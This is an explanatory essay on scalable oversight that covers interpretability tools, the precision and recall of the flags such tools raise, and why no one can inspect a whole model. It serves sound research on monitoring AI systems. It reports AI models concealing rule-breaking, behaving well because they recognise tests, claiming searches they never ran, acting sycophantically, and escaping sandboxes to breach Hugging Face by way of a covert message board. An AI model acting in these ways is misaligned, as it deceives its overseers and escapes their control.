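# Scalable oversight by directing human attention instead of inspecting whole AI models

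## What an AI model consists of and what overseers can look at

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for people to check unaided. One approach assumes that nobody will read and understand a whole model. Its proponents build tools that direct overseers, the people who judge whether a model is safe or behaves as intended, to the parts, inputs or records most worth examining. The need for these tools is clearest in the weeks before a release.

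On 26 October 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses the biological risks of AI models, access to unreleased variants of its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio sent preliminary findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one finding that led OpenAI to change the model. Companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests asks a model to help evade that screening. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in the test. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. (Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout, though a determined user can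 sometimes get around filters.)

SecureBio could find this in four days because it already had a test for it. A fault that nobody has thought to test for is much harder to find in that time, and short schedules are normal. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio got four business days to test the earlier GPT-6 Astra, although a voluntary standard for independent evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, citing a Financial Times investigation, reports that GPT-4 went through six months of testing in 2023, while testers had days for o3 in 2025. Teams inside the companies can have even less time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the report that accompanied the model, describes a 24-hour window in which a small group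 ran about a dozen assessments in parallel before staff could use the model in coding tools that act on their own.

### How training produces a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for each possible next token. The function contains billions or more adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets their values.

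In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but doesn't behave in a consistent way. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers as the developer would like. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the developer chooses how attempts are scored but not how the model earns a high score, the model can learn to score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

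No one ever writes down how the model should work inside. Developers design the training process, but they do not need to understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

### Weights, activations, training data and transcripts

An overseer who wants to know what training has produced can examine four things.

A model's weights, together with the program that runs them, determine its probabilities for every possible input, including inputs that nobody has tried, but no one can read the weights. The obvious unit to study, a single artificial neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things. Even tiny models can be opaque. A small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used Fourier transforms to do it, and researchers worked this out only in retrospect. Sharkey and colleagues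 observe that the field mostly studies activations and pays little attention to how the weights compute them.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing a particular input. They exist only when the model runs, so overseers can use them to learn only about inputs that somebody has chosen to run. They can provide information that the model's text doesn't. Anthropic found that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview had, very rarely, broken a rule and then hidden it. One version obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its submission should not look too accurate. During such episodes, Anthropic's researchers saw activity that they associate with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the model's outputs and written reasoning were ambiguous. Anthropic concludes that these versions were aware that they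 were deceiving. That claim is stronger than the activations alone support, because somebody had to decide what each pattern of activity meant.

Overseers can see from the training data what a model could have learned, and from the reinforcement learning records which attempts earned a high score. They can't tell from either what the model will carry over to new situations. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw some reward hacking loosely similar to the later incidents but could not tell how it would generalise to real use. Anthropic says it was unaware of the level of risk when it first let staff use the model.

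Overseers can also look at a model's outputs and transcripts. A transcript records a whole session, including the user's messages, the model's replies, its use of tools and any reasoning it writes out. Transcripts are the most direct evidence of behaviour available, and most safety testing relies on them. However, the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. Models also often recognise that they are being tested. When researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it recognised standard safety tests 98.9 to 100% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Any set of transcripts is also only a sample, so it can miss rare faults. If a thousand independent, representative transcripts contain no faults, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand sessions, at the usual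 95% confidence. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Features, and how researchers put names to them

Activations are long lists of numbers, so overseers need a unit smaller than the whole list but more meaningful than a single number. The usual unit is the feature, a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to represent one concept. Suppose a toy model produces three numbers for each token, and for "bonjour" they are a = (2, 1, 0). If the direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) represents French text, the feature's strength on "bonjour" is the dot product a · d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. On an English word, it should be near zero.

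Real models seem to pack in far more concepts than they have numbers to hold them, which is possible because only a few concepts are active at any moment. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the packing. Its encoder converts the activations a into a long list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction â. In a common version, training minimises

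‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Given a line from a French recipe, a good SAE might return two large strengths, one for French and one for cooking. Nobody has to name the concepts in advance, and this is the main attraction for an overseer who does not know what to look for.

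The dictionary is always incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one built with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. What an SAE finds also depends on its training text. SAEs trained on general web-style text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had one. So if no worrying feature was active, that is only weak evidence that nothing worrying happened. Developers still use SAEs. Anthropic tried using SAE features to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Crosscoders, which are closely related to SAEs, can cover many layers of a model with one dictionary.

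An SAE's features come without labels. To interpret one, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. With millions of features to label, a language model has to do this reading and write a short label for each, such as "instructions about medicine doses". To test the label, a person or a second language model uses it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new passages. The label scores higher the closer these predictions are to the measured activations. If the feature also responds to cake recipes, the predictions for those passages will be wrong and the score will drop.

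Skipping the scoring step is risky because people find patterns easily. In one study of BERT, an early language model, annotators interpreted the same directions very differently depending on which text collection the top passages came from. Researchers can even produce plausible labels for directions they picked arbitrarily.

A good score shows only that the feature correlates with a concept. To test whether the feature affects behaviour, researchers use steering. They strengthen or suppress the feature while the model runs, for instance by adding a multiple of d to the activations, and check whether the output changes. If strengthening the French feature makes the model answer an English question in French, that is good evidence for the label. Steering is also useful in testing. For example, Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview included a variant in which the model's awareness of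 being evaluated was suppressed.

### Measuring how well a tool finds faults

A fault is a property or behaviour of the model that the overseer would want to know about and correct. Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain a fault, and a tool selects 100 transcripts, 15 of which contain one. The base rate is the share of all items that contain a fault, here 20 of 10,000, or 0.2%. Recall is the share of faults that the tool catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of selected items that contain a fault, here 15 of 100, or 15%. An overseer who reads only the selected transcripts finds a fault in about one in seven, compared with one in 500 when reading at random, but misses the five faulty transcripts that the tool did not select.

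Many tools give each item a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often summarise these scores with the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Scoring at random gives 0.5 on average. Suppose two faulty transcripts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each faulty transcript with each sound one gives six pairs, and the faulty one scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

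AUROC does not depend on the base rate, and precision depends on it heavily. Anthropic's automated monitoring of Mythos Preview turned up clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. Imagine a detector that catches 99% of cover-ups and wrongly picks out only 1% of innocent transcripts. If one transcript in a million contained a cover-up, about one selection in ten thousand would be real, despite an AUROC that would look superb in a paper. (Anthropic's figure counts what its monitoring found. The true base rate would be higher if the monitoring missed some.)

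### Judging an answer and judging a disposition

Much early work on scalable oversight was about getting single answers right. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most skills relevant to a task. In its experiment, which used a design researchers call sandwiching, participants answered hard questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot and did better than either they or the chatbot had done alone.

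To judge what a model is disposed to do, an overseer needs to know how it will behave across all the situations it may meet, and how often it will go wrong. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann's talk on the work of the research nonprofit Transluce, contrasts the classic approach of checking whether a model matches human judgements or gets its tasks right with overseeing a deployed system, which requires learning the range of things it might do. Her example is a conversation in which the model Qwen advised a distressed user to injure themselves, behaviour that most conversations would never have revealed.

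The two judgements can differ even on an ordinary request. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-5.1 had been using its browser tool as a calculator while telling users that it had run a web search. A reviewer who checked only the sums could have approved every answer. The researchers argue they would have caught this before release with a method that takes real conversations from an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often each kind of misbehaviour appears.

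Judgements about dispositions still rest on single cases. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as measuring a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its capabilities, and reduces this to a question about one input: "did the model do the right thing?" Choosing the inputs is difficult. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is hard to get results that are informative outside the specific settings of a test. Tools that direct attention mainly help with judgements about dispositions, which are the main concern from here on.

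### What a flag is

A flag is a tool's signal that a human should examine a particular item, which may be a feature, an input, a transcript or a behaviour. In the simplest case, the tool computes a score s(x) for each item x and flags either those above a threshold or the k highest, where k is the number of items the overseer has time to read. The overseer examines flagged items first and decides what each one is, because a flag alone doesn't establish that an item is a fault.

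A tool's output is a verdict if the tool itself makes the decision, and a flag if it leaves the decision to a person. When an early version of Mythos Preview tried to launch a process with elevated permissions inside Claude Code, an automatic safeguard blocked it with no person involved. Anthropic's offline monitoring produced flags by surfacing transcripts that people could then investigate. The same classifier could do either job, but a wrong verdict takes effect directly instead of just wasting some reading time.

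An explanation gives a reason for what the model did or what a component does. A feature's label, for example, is a small explanation. A flag may come without an explanation. A tool may flag a transcript only because the model's activations on it are unusual, and leave the overseer to find out why. Explanations make flags quicker to check, but they can be wrong, as the BERT annotators' explanations were.

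In a test, the overseer chooses in advance what to look for. SecureBio's screening-evasion requests worked as a test because someone had already thought of screening evasion. By contrast, the automated behavioural audits that Anthropic ran throughout Mythos Preview's training struggled to imitate the long sessions on networked computers where the reckless behaviour occurred, so its severity became clear only in internal use.

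Tests and flags can overlap. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a chosen internal state, such as deception. It tests only for that state, but an overseer who runs it over a million transcripts can also use the results to flag which ones to read.

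## The argument that people cannot inspect a whole model

Whole-model inspection means examining and understanding every part of a model that could affect its behaviour. If people could do this, they would have little need for flags. The argument that they can't has five premises and concludes that overseers have to choose what to examine. Some of the field's leading researchers have hoped that people could inspect whole models, and this section starts with their case because much of the argument is a reply to it.

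### The hope of reading everything

An overseer who understood every part of a model could rule out a fault, which is impossible from any sample of its behaviour. Any part of a network might cause bad behaviour, so a tool that covers only some parts can find a fault but can't rule one out.

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, thought that people could inspect a whole model. Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) sets out Olah's reasoning, although Hubinger warns that the post is his own interpretation. Developers would inspect a model before deploying it, and if it had learned something dangerous, they would throw it away and try again. Olah wanted these inspections to catch problems reliably. To measure progress, his team used an "auditing game". One researcher alters an image classifier, perhaps so that it labels any picture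 of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. A second researcher then studies the altered network to work out what changed, without looking at any of its errors.

Olah compared full understanding to reverse compilation, which turns a program's machine code back into code a programmer can read. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. He thought people could produce it with enough effort, even if that meant looking at every neuron. The plan assumed that the model was not actively trying to deceive the tools.

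In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted a "brain scan" for models, a checkup highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself bet on five to ten years, and he worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive sooner. As evidence of progress, he described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

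Amodei's goal of a brain scan is more modest than Olah's goal of readable code. A doctor reading an MRI scan doesn't examine every cell, because the image shows where to look. If Anthropic builds a brain scan for models, it will flag possible problems for people to examine and miss unusually few of them. The argument that people cannot inspect a whole model counts against Amodei's goal only if the scan would require a complete understanding of the model.

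### Premise 1: There is too much to read

Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers with 28,672 neurons in each, or about 2.3 million neurons. Inspecting each neuron for one minute would take one person about 19 years of full-time work. There are even more features than neurons. One small research dictionary has 131,072 features. Anthropic found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

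Studying what models do instead of what is inside them still leaves people with too much to read. A single collection of transcripts in Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing what AI agents have done, can contain 400 million tokens, or roughly 300 million words. Reading it all would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

The number of parts in a model may overstate the work of inspecting it, however. A computer processor has billions of transistors, but engineers can understand it because the same few circuits repeat. Circuits also recur in neural networks. Olah's team found that different image networks recognise dogs in the same way, by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combining the two. Someone who understands this circuit in one network can recognise it in others. And if researchers found that deception could arise only in one module of a network,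 overseers could study that module and skip the rest.

But a processor's designers put the repetition there and kept the plans. Nobody has plans for a trained network, so researchers would first have to establish what each module does and that nothing outside the chosen one matters. An overseer who then studied only that module would still be selecting what to inspect, though for a very good reason. Olah's readable code would leave overseers in a similar position, since nobody reads the Linux kernel from start to finish, and its maintainers work by reviewing proposed changes.

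### Premise 2: Nobody has a reliable key to the parts

Single neurons don't each have one clear meaning, which makes the volume of material harder to inspect. Sharkey and colleagues report that larger components are no better. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, also respond to several unrelated things, and some concepts seem to span several layers. A model's concepts may also differ from the ones people would use. Image models tend to recognise elephants more by the texture of their skin than by their shape, and some have identified fish by the fingers of the people holding them.

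Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly decode a model's internal representations. But if Amodei is right that there may be a billion concepts in a model, Anthropic's 30 million features cover at most about 3% of them.

An optimist can answer that methods for interpreting models are improving quickly, and that better models may be easier to interpret. Amodei pointed out that researchers could identify millions of concepts inside a model, which they could not do a year earlier. Olah noticed that InceptionV1, an image network, had clearer concepts than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He theorized that weak models rely on muddled concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones.

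Olah expected the trend to end at around human-level performance, after which a model's concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien. More recent evidence comes from Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which spent much of 2024 working on SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would work on problems where it could test its progress. Part of the reason was that the reconstruction error of SAEs "shows no signs of going away". Another obstacle is self-repair. When researchers suppress one component, others compensate, so researchers can't cleanly tell what the first component was doing. Modern models also act over many turns and tool calls, and this behaviour is much more complicated than a single prediction. The team had also expected classifiers built from SAE features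 to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still found SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The team takes a softer position in writing. It can't rule out that full reverse-engineering would work with more time and investment, and it calls this one bet among several.

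The team's main example of a more promising approach comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested, then subtracted this direction while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

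The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5, but they understood enough to investigate their existing suspicion that it was recognising the tests. The case is good evidence that people can investigate a suspicion without understanding the whole model, but much weaker evidence that they can find a fault nobody suspects.

### Premise 3: Prepared tests find only what their authors thought of

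If people can't read the model, they might rely on testing it. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that because people write the tests, the tests cover only risks that people have already thought of and learned to measure. Auditing a new model for unanticipated risks is like looking for security flaws in a million lines of code without knowing what they might be. Unexpected faults do reach users. In April 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people too readily.

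Testers can find faults, though, without describing them in detail or thinking of the particular conversations in advance. Transluce has trained AI models to search for prompts that bring out a broadly defined kind of behaviour. In one version, a second model judges whether each response contains harmful advice that is realistic and unexpected, and the training process rewards the searching model when it does. Across more than 40 million tokens of inputs, these searches found encouragement of self-harm, anger towards the user and responses that reinforced delusions.

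This weakens the premise but doesn't remove it. Somebody still has to write the description that the judge applies. A coding assistant that quietly steered every customer towards one cloud provider could pass a search for harmful advice, because its advice would be good apart from the favouritism. A wide search also returns more results than people have time to read. Tools that flag changes or unusual processing don't need a description of the fault, which is their main advantage over tests. However, their designers still decide what counts as a change or as unusual.

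### Premise 4: Human time is limited, so oversight has a budget

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, describes the typical AI as taking a great many actions. A person could eventually understand any one of them, but only by spending far more time than people have for each. Shlegeris thinks this case is more important than the one people often imagine, in which a vastly superior AI takes actions no human could understand.

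Suppose an AI agent has to fix a bug. It writes some code, runs tests and submits the change. Given an afternoon, a reviewer can probably go through everything the agent did, study the relevant parts of the program and judge whether the change is good or contains a vulnerability, even without knowing the best possible fix. If the agent submits hundreds of changes a day, people won't have time to review them all this carefully.

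The overseer therefore has to decide how much time to spend on each action, and this determines how subtle a fault they can catch. If they divide 100 hours equally among 10,000 changes, each change gets 36 seconds, and they will miss any vulnerability that takes two hours to recognise. Shlegeris sees the purpose of scalable oversight as getting better judgements for the same amount of human time, or equally good ones for less. Flags help by letting the overseer spend more time on some changes than on others. If an agent has to wait for approval before doing something potentially catastrophic, a slow review also delays its work, even when the review takes little human time.

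Shlegeris suggests a reason developers might pay for more review. If larger models learn more from each human judgement, the best way to train them may be to collect far fewer judgements and spend much more on each. This would help with training, where a limited number of good examples can influence behaviour in general. It would help less once the model is in use, because any unreviewed action can do harm by itself, so somebody would still have to decide which actions to review, however much the developer spends on each.

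A harder problem for the premise is that some actions may be too subtle to review on any budget. Shlegeris concedes that a review is in effect impossible if it would cost more than the whole project can spend. A flag would then direct the overseer to something they could not judge. He doesn't expect this to be the main difficulty with the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, because he thinks they won't be much smarter than people. If he is wrong about that, directing attention will be much less useful. Reading everything would not work either, because the overseer could not understand it.

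### Premise 5: Checking a suspected fault is cheaper than finding it

A flag saves time only if the overseer can check it fairly quickly. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, argues that most oversight tasks allow this. For example, finding a situation in which a coding assistant inserts malware into a user's program may take an enormous search, but confirming it once found is easy.

In *Oversight Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2026) wants to use this difference to build AI "oversight assistants", whose job is to understand other AI models and report to people in terms they can act on. If a computer can check an assistant's answers, developers can train the assistant on huge numbers of them, much as they train models to do mathematics and write code. Steinhardt divides what overseers want to know into three questions: what happened, what could happen, and why. Each can apply to a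 model's behaviour, its internals or its training data.

| | Behaviour | Internals | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Which of these transcripts contain flattery? | What does this feature respond to? | Which training texts discuss dangerous viruses? |
| What could happen? | Which prompts would bring out harmful advice? | Which inputs would activate this feature? | Which fine-tuning examples would produce this behaviour? |
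| Why? | Which part of the prompt caused this reply? | Which features caused it? | Which training examples caused it? |

Some answers are easier to check than others. One working example is enough to show that something could happen. To check a claim about why something happened, a researcher can change the supposed cause and see whether the effect changes as predicted. An account of what did happen is harder to check, because a summary of a million transcripts can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the fact that matters. Steinhardt proposes comparing rival summaries, since people should prefer one that includes the missing fact, but this works only if at least one of the summaries includes it.

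Some faults are also nearly as hard to confirm as to find. A model might cheat on a programming task so skilfully that expert programmers can't tell, or it might sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability) on safety research. Steinhardt replies that such complicated properties should break down into simpler ones that people can verify, and that a good enough assistant could combine them. For now this is a hope, and his colleagues' example shows where it could go wrong.

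Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026) turns the question of sandbagging into a short program. The program generates 20 tasks and gives each to the model twice, once with a label marking it as a safety evaluation and once without. Another AI model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10, and the program reports sandbagging if

average score without the label − average score with the label > 1.5

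Anyone with access to the model can run this check with little effort, partly because it addresses a narrower and easier question than the original one. It would show no gap if the model did poor work on safety research with or without the label, or if the model could recognise a test without being told. The AI judge might also miss subtle flaws in the model's work.

An AI can also cause harm that it never considered. For example, an AI might plan a large mining project that contaminates a town's water as a side effect. If it never thought about the town, its activations might contain nothing that looked malicious, and even an overseer who inspected the whole model would still have to work out the plan's consequences for themselves.

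The premise is therefore true of faults that a clear example can demonstrate, such as inserted malware or advice to self-harm, but doubtful for skilled sandbagging and harmful side effects. Even where it is true, an example can prove only that a fault exists, and there is no equally easy way to prove that a fault is absent.

### Whether an AI could inspect the model for us

Having AI do the reading seems to remove many of these difficulties. AI systems don't get tired, can be run as thousands of copies, and can already label neurons in bulk. They may not need to be especially powerful. Transluce trained a version of Llama-8B, a small model, to describe what makes neurons activate, and its descriptions predicted the neurons' activity better than those of the much larger GPT-4. Steinhardt acknowledges that the small model probably owed some of its score to writing descriptions that suited the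 language model making the predictions. But he adds that the higher-scoring descriptions did seem better when the team spot-checked them by hand.

Transluce now proposes to do this on a much larger scale, by writing about 100,000 programs that each run an experiment on a model, and running each program on about 10,000 inputs. An oversight assistant would learn to predict the results. Every run produces its own correct answer, so the training data would be accurate about whatever the program measured. An overseer could ask the finished assistant a question in ordinary language, and the assistant would write a program that expressed the question, explain why it chose that program, and suggest inputs. The overseer could then run the program to check the answer. Transluce has no results yet, but the plan includes stages at which it expects to learn whether the approach is working.

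Even if an AI could inspect every part of a model, it would still have to tell a person what it found. A report with one sentence about each neuron in Llama-3.1 70B would be 2.3 million sentences long, and the overseer would have to choose which of them to read. If the report were two pages long, the AI would have chosen what to include, and the overseer would have to decide whether to trust it about everything it left out.

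To establish that trust, the overseer could give the AI assistant some models with known faults and see how many it finds, or rerun the experiments behind a random selection of its claims. Steinhardt also expects that the assistant can be much smaller than the model it studies, which he thinks makes it less likely to develop strange behaviour. These are good reasons to build such assistants, but both checks are still selective, because the overseer has to choose which faults to test and which claims to check.

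A developer could go further and let the AI's conclusions take effect without human review, instead of having the AI flag things for people to check. Somebody would still have to decide that the AI was reliable enough for this, based on whatever evidence they had time to examine.

### What the argument establishes

The first and fourth premises are enough to show that selection is unavoidable, because there is more material than people have time to examine. Better dictionaries would weaken the second premise, and broader searches have already weakened the third, but neither would give overseers enough time to read everything. The fifth premise matters because there would be little point in flagging an item if checking it took as long as finding the fault without help.

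None of this shows that any existing tool selects well. Random sampling is also a way to select items, and it gives an unbiased estimate of how common a fault is. A tool that keeps sending people to the wrong places could be worse than random sampling. Anthropic cautions that a single comparison between two models can surface thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful risks. The case for a particular tool has to rest on measurements of how many faults it catches and how much time people need to find them among its flags.

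## How much human time a flag saves and how many faults it loses

How much reading a tool saves depends on its recall, its false-positive rate (the share of harmless items it flags) and the base rate of faults in the model being examined. The base rate is usually tiny for serious faults.

### Calculating precision with Bayes' rule

Suppose an overseer has N items, and a share b of them are faulty. A tool with recall r flags N × b × r of the faulty items. If its false-positive rate is f, it also flags N × (1 − b) × f harmless ones. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the precision, and N cancels out:

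precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is easier to use with odds. Before any flagging, the odds that an item is faulty are b to 1 − b, and a flag multiplies those odds by r/f. A tool with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate multiplies the odds by 18. Its flags are right about 95% of the time if half of all items are faulty, but less than 2% of the time if one item in a thousand is faulty.

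Test collections tend to resemble the half-faulty case. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) assembles about 6,200 transcripts to test monitors for AI agent misuse, and in one part 582 of 1,165 transcripts are harmful. The paper notes that misuse is much rarer in the real world than in a benchmark designed to study it. It therefore reports recall at a false-positive rate below 10%, a measure that doesn't depend on the share of harmful transcripts. That limit is still generous, since it allows up to 100,000 false flags per million harmless conversations.

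People who build intrusion detectors for computer networks have known about the problem for longer. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that a useful detector needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still did not clearly understand how low the false-alarm rate must be.

### A worked example with two filters

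Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a dictionary of 131,072 features to compare two models. Suppose 20 of those features correspond to faults, and a person needs two minutes to review each feature. (These two numbers and the error rates below are illustrative.) Reviewing every feature would take about 4,369 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

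A tool with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 18 of the 20 faults and about 6,553 harmless features. A second filter, such as a language model that reads each feature's top passages or an automatic steering test, then checks only the flagged features. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones.

| | Features to read | Hours | Faults among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
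| No tool | 131,072 | 4,369 | 20 | 0.015% |
| First tool | 6,571 | 219 | 18 | 0.3% |
| First tool, then second filter | 148 | 5 | 17 | 11.5% |

The first tool removes 95% of the reading and loses two faults. Its precision is low, but it cuts the overseer's reading per fault from 218 hours to about 12. The second filter saves another 214 hours and loses about one more fault. A third filter with the same error rates as the second would save barely four hours and lose nearly one more fault, so at some point it is better to stop filtering and read what remains.

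The second filter has to keep only 2% of the features that the first tool wrongly flagged, and these may be unusually hard to classify. If both tools react to alarming vocabulary, for example, both would mistake a feature about medicine doses for one about poisoning. The second filter might then keep 20% of the false flags, and the overseer would need 44 hours to read about 1,328 features.

Developers already combine low-compute and high-compute filters in this way. LASER, a method from OpenAI, uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to select the data most worth evaluating.

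### Why a good AUROC can go with low precision

If the scores of faulty and harmless features follow bell curves of equal width, the first tool in the example has an AUROC of about 0.98, although only 0.3% of the features it flags are faulty.

AUROC compares one fault with one harmless feature at a time, but each fault on the overseer's list is ranked against 131,052 harmless features. With an AUROC of 0.98, about 2% of them, or some 2,500, score higher than a given fault on average. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, explain that such scores can mislead because people naturally misread specificity, the share of harmless items that a tool leaves alone. A specificity of 95% sounds high, but here it would mean flagging about 6,550 harmless features.

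The effect appears even when faults are far more common. *Validating the validation* simulates a drug screen with 100 active compounds among 10,000 inactive ones. Scores are normally distributed around 0.6 for active compounds and 0.4 for inactive ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. A cut-off at 0.6 would catch half of the active compounds and about 230 inactive ones, for a precision of 18%.

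*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall for rare events, and calculating AUROC only over false-positive rates that reviewers could handle. It adds that precision is also misleading if the test set contains a larger share of positive cases than occurs in practice.

### A fixed threshold or a ranked list

An overseer can review every feature that scores above a fixed threshold, or rank the features by score and review them from the top until time runs out. Suppose they have only the first tool and one 40-hour week, which is enough to review 1,200 features. If they review the tool's 6,571 flags in no particular order, they will reach about three of the 20 faults. If they start with the highest scores, the same bell curves imply that they will reach about 14. They would reach the first ten within eight hours, but would need another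 211 hours to reach 18.

Ranking is clearly better than a fixed threshold for a person with limited time, provided the scores are informative near the top. But a list of the top 1,200 features is just as long when the model is sound, and it gives the overseer no sign that they can stop. With a fixed threshold, a sudden jump in the number of flags is a warning. A system that has to block actions automatically also needs a threshold, because it can't wait for the rest of the list.

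### From a flag to a correction

A flag does no good unless somebody corrects the fault. For any one fault:

P(corrected) = P(flagged) × P(recognised, given flagged) × P(acted on, given recognised)

The two filters in the example together flag 85.5% of faults. If reviewers recognise 60% of the faults they are shown, and the developer acts on 80% of those, the developer would correct about eight of the 20 faults. The rest of the table shows the effect of raising each factor to 100% in turn.

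| | Flagged | Recognised | Acted on | Corrected | Faults corrected, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 85.5% | 60% | 80% | 41% | 8.2 |
| Perfect flagging | 100% | 60% | 80% | 48% | 9.6 |
| Perfect recognition | 85.5% | 100% | 80% | 68% | 13.7 |
| Perfect follow-up | 85.5% | 60% | 100% | 51% | 10.3 |

Recognition has the most room for improvement here because it starts lowest. Improving the detector alone could catch at most 1.4 more faults. Recognition presumably depends on how long the reviewer spends on each item, and Shlegeris, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, suggested studying how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources put into it.

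OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how a fault can get through the later stages when people are examining the right model but don't recognise the fault clearly enough to stop a launch. The update had done well in the company's prepared tests and in a trial with a small number of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable results and launched anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

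A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Another team had seen an agent use the message board in late May. Yet OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July. Better recall would not have helped with the June alert, because the tool had already caught the activity.

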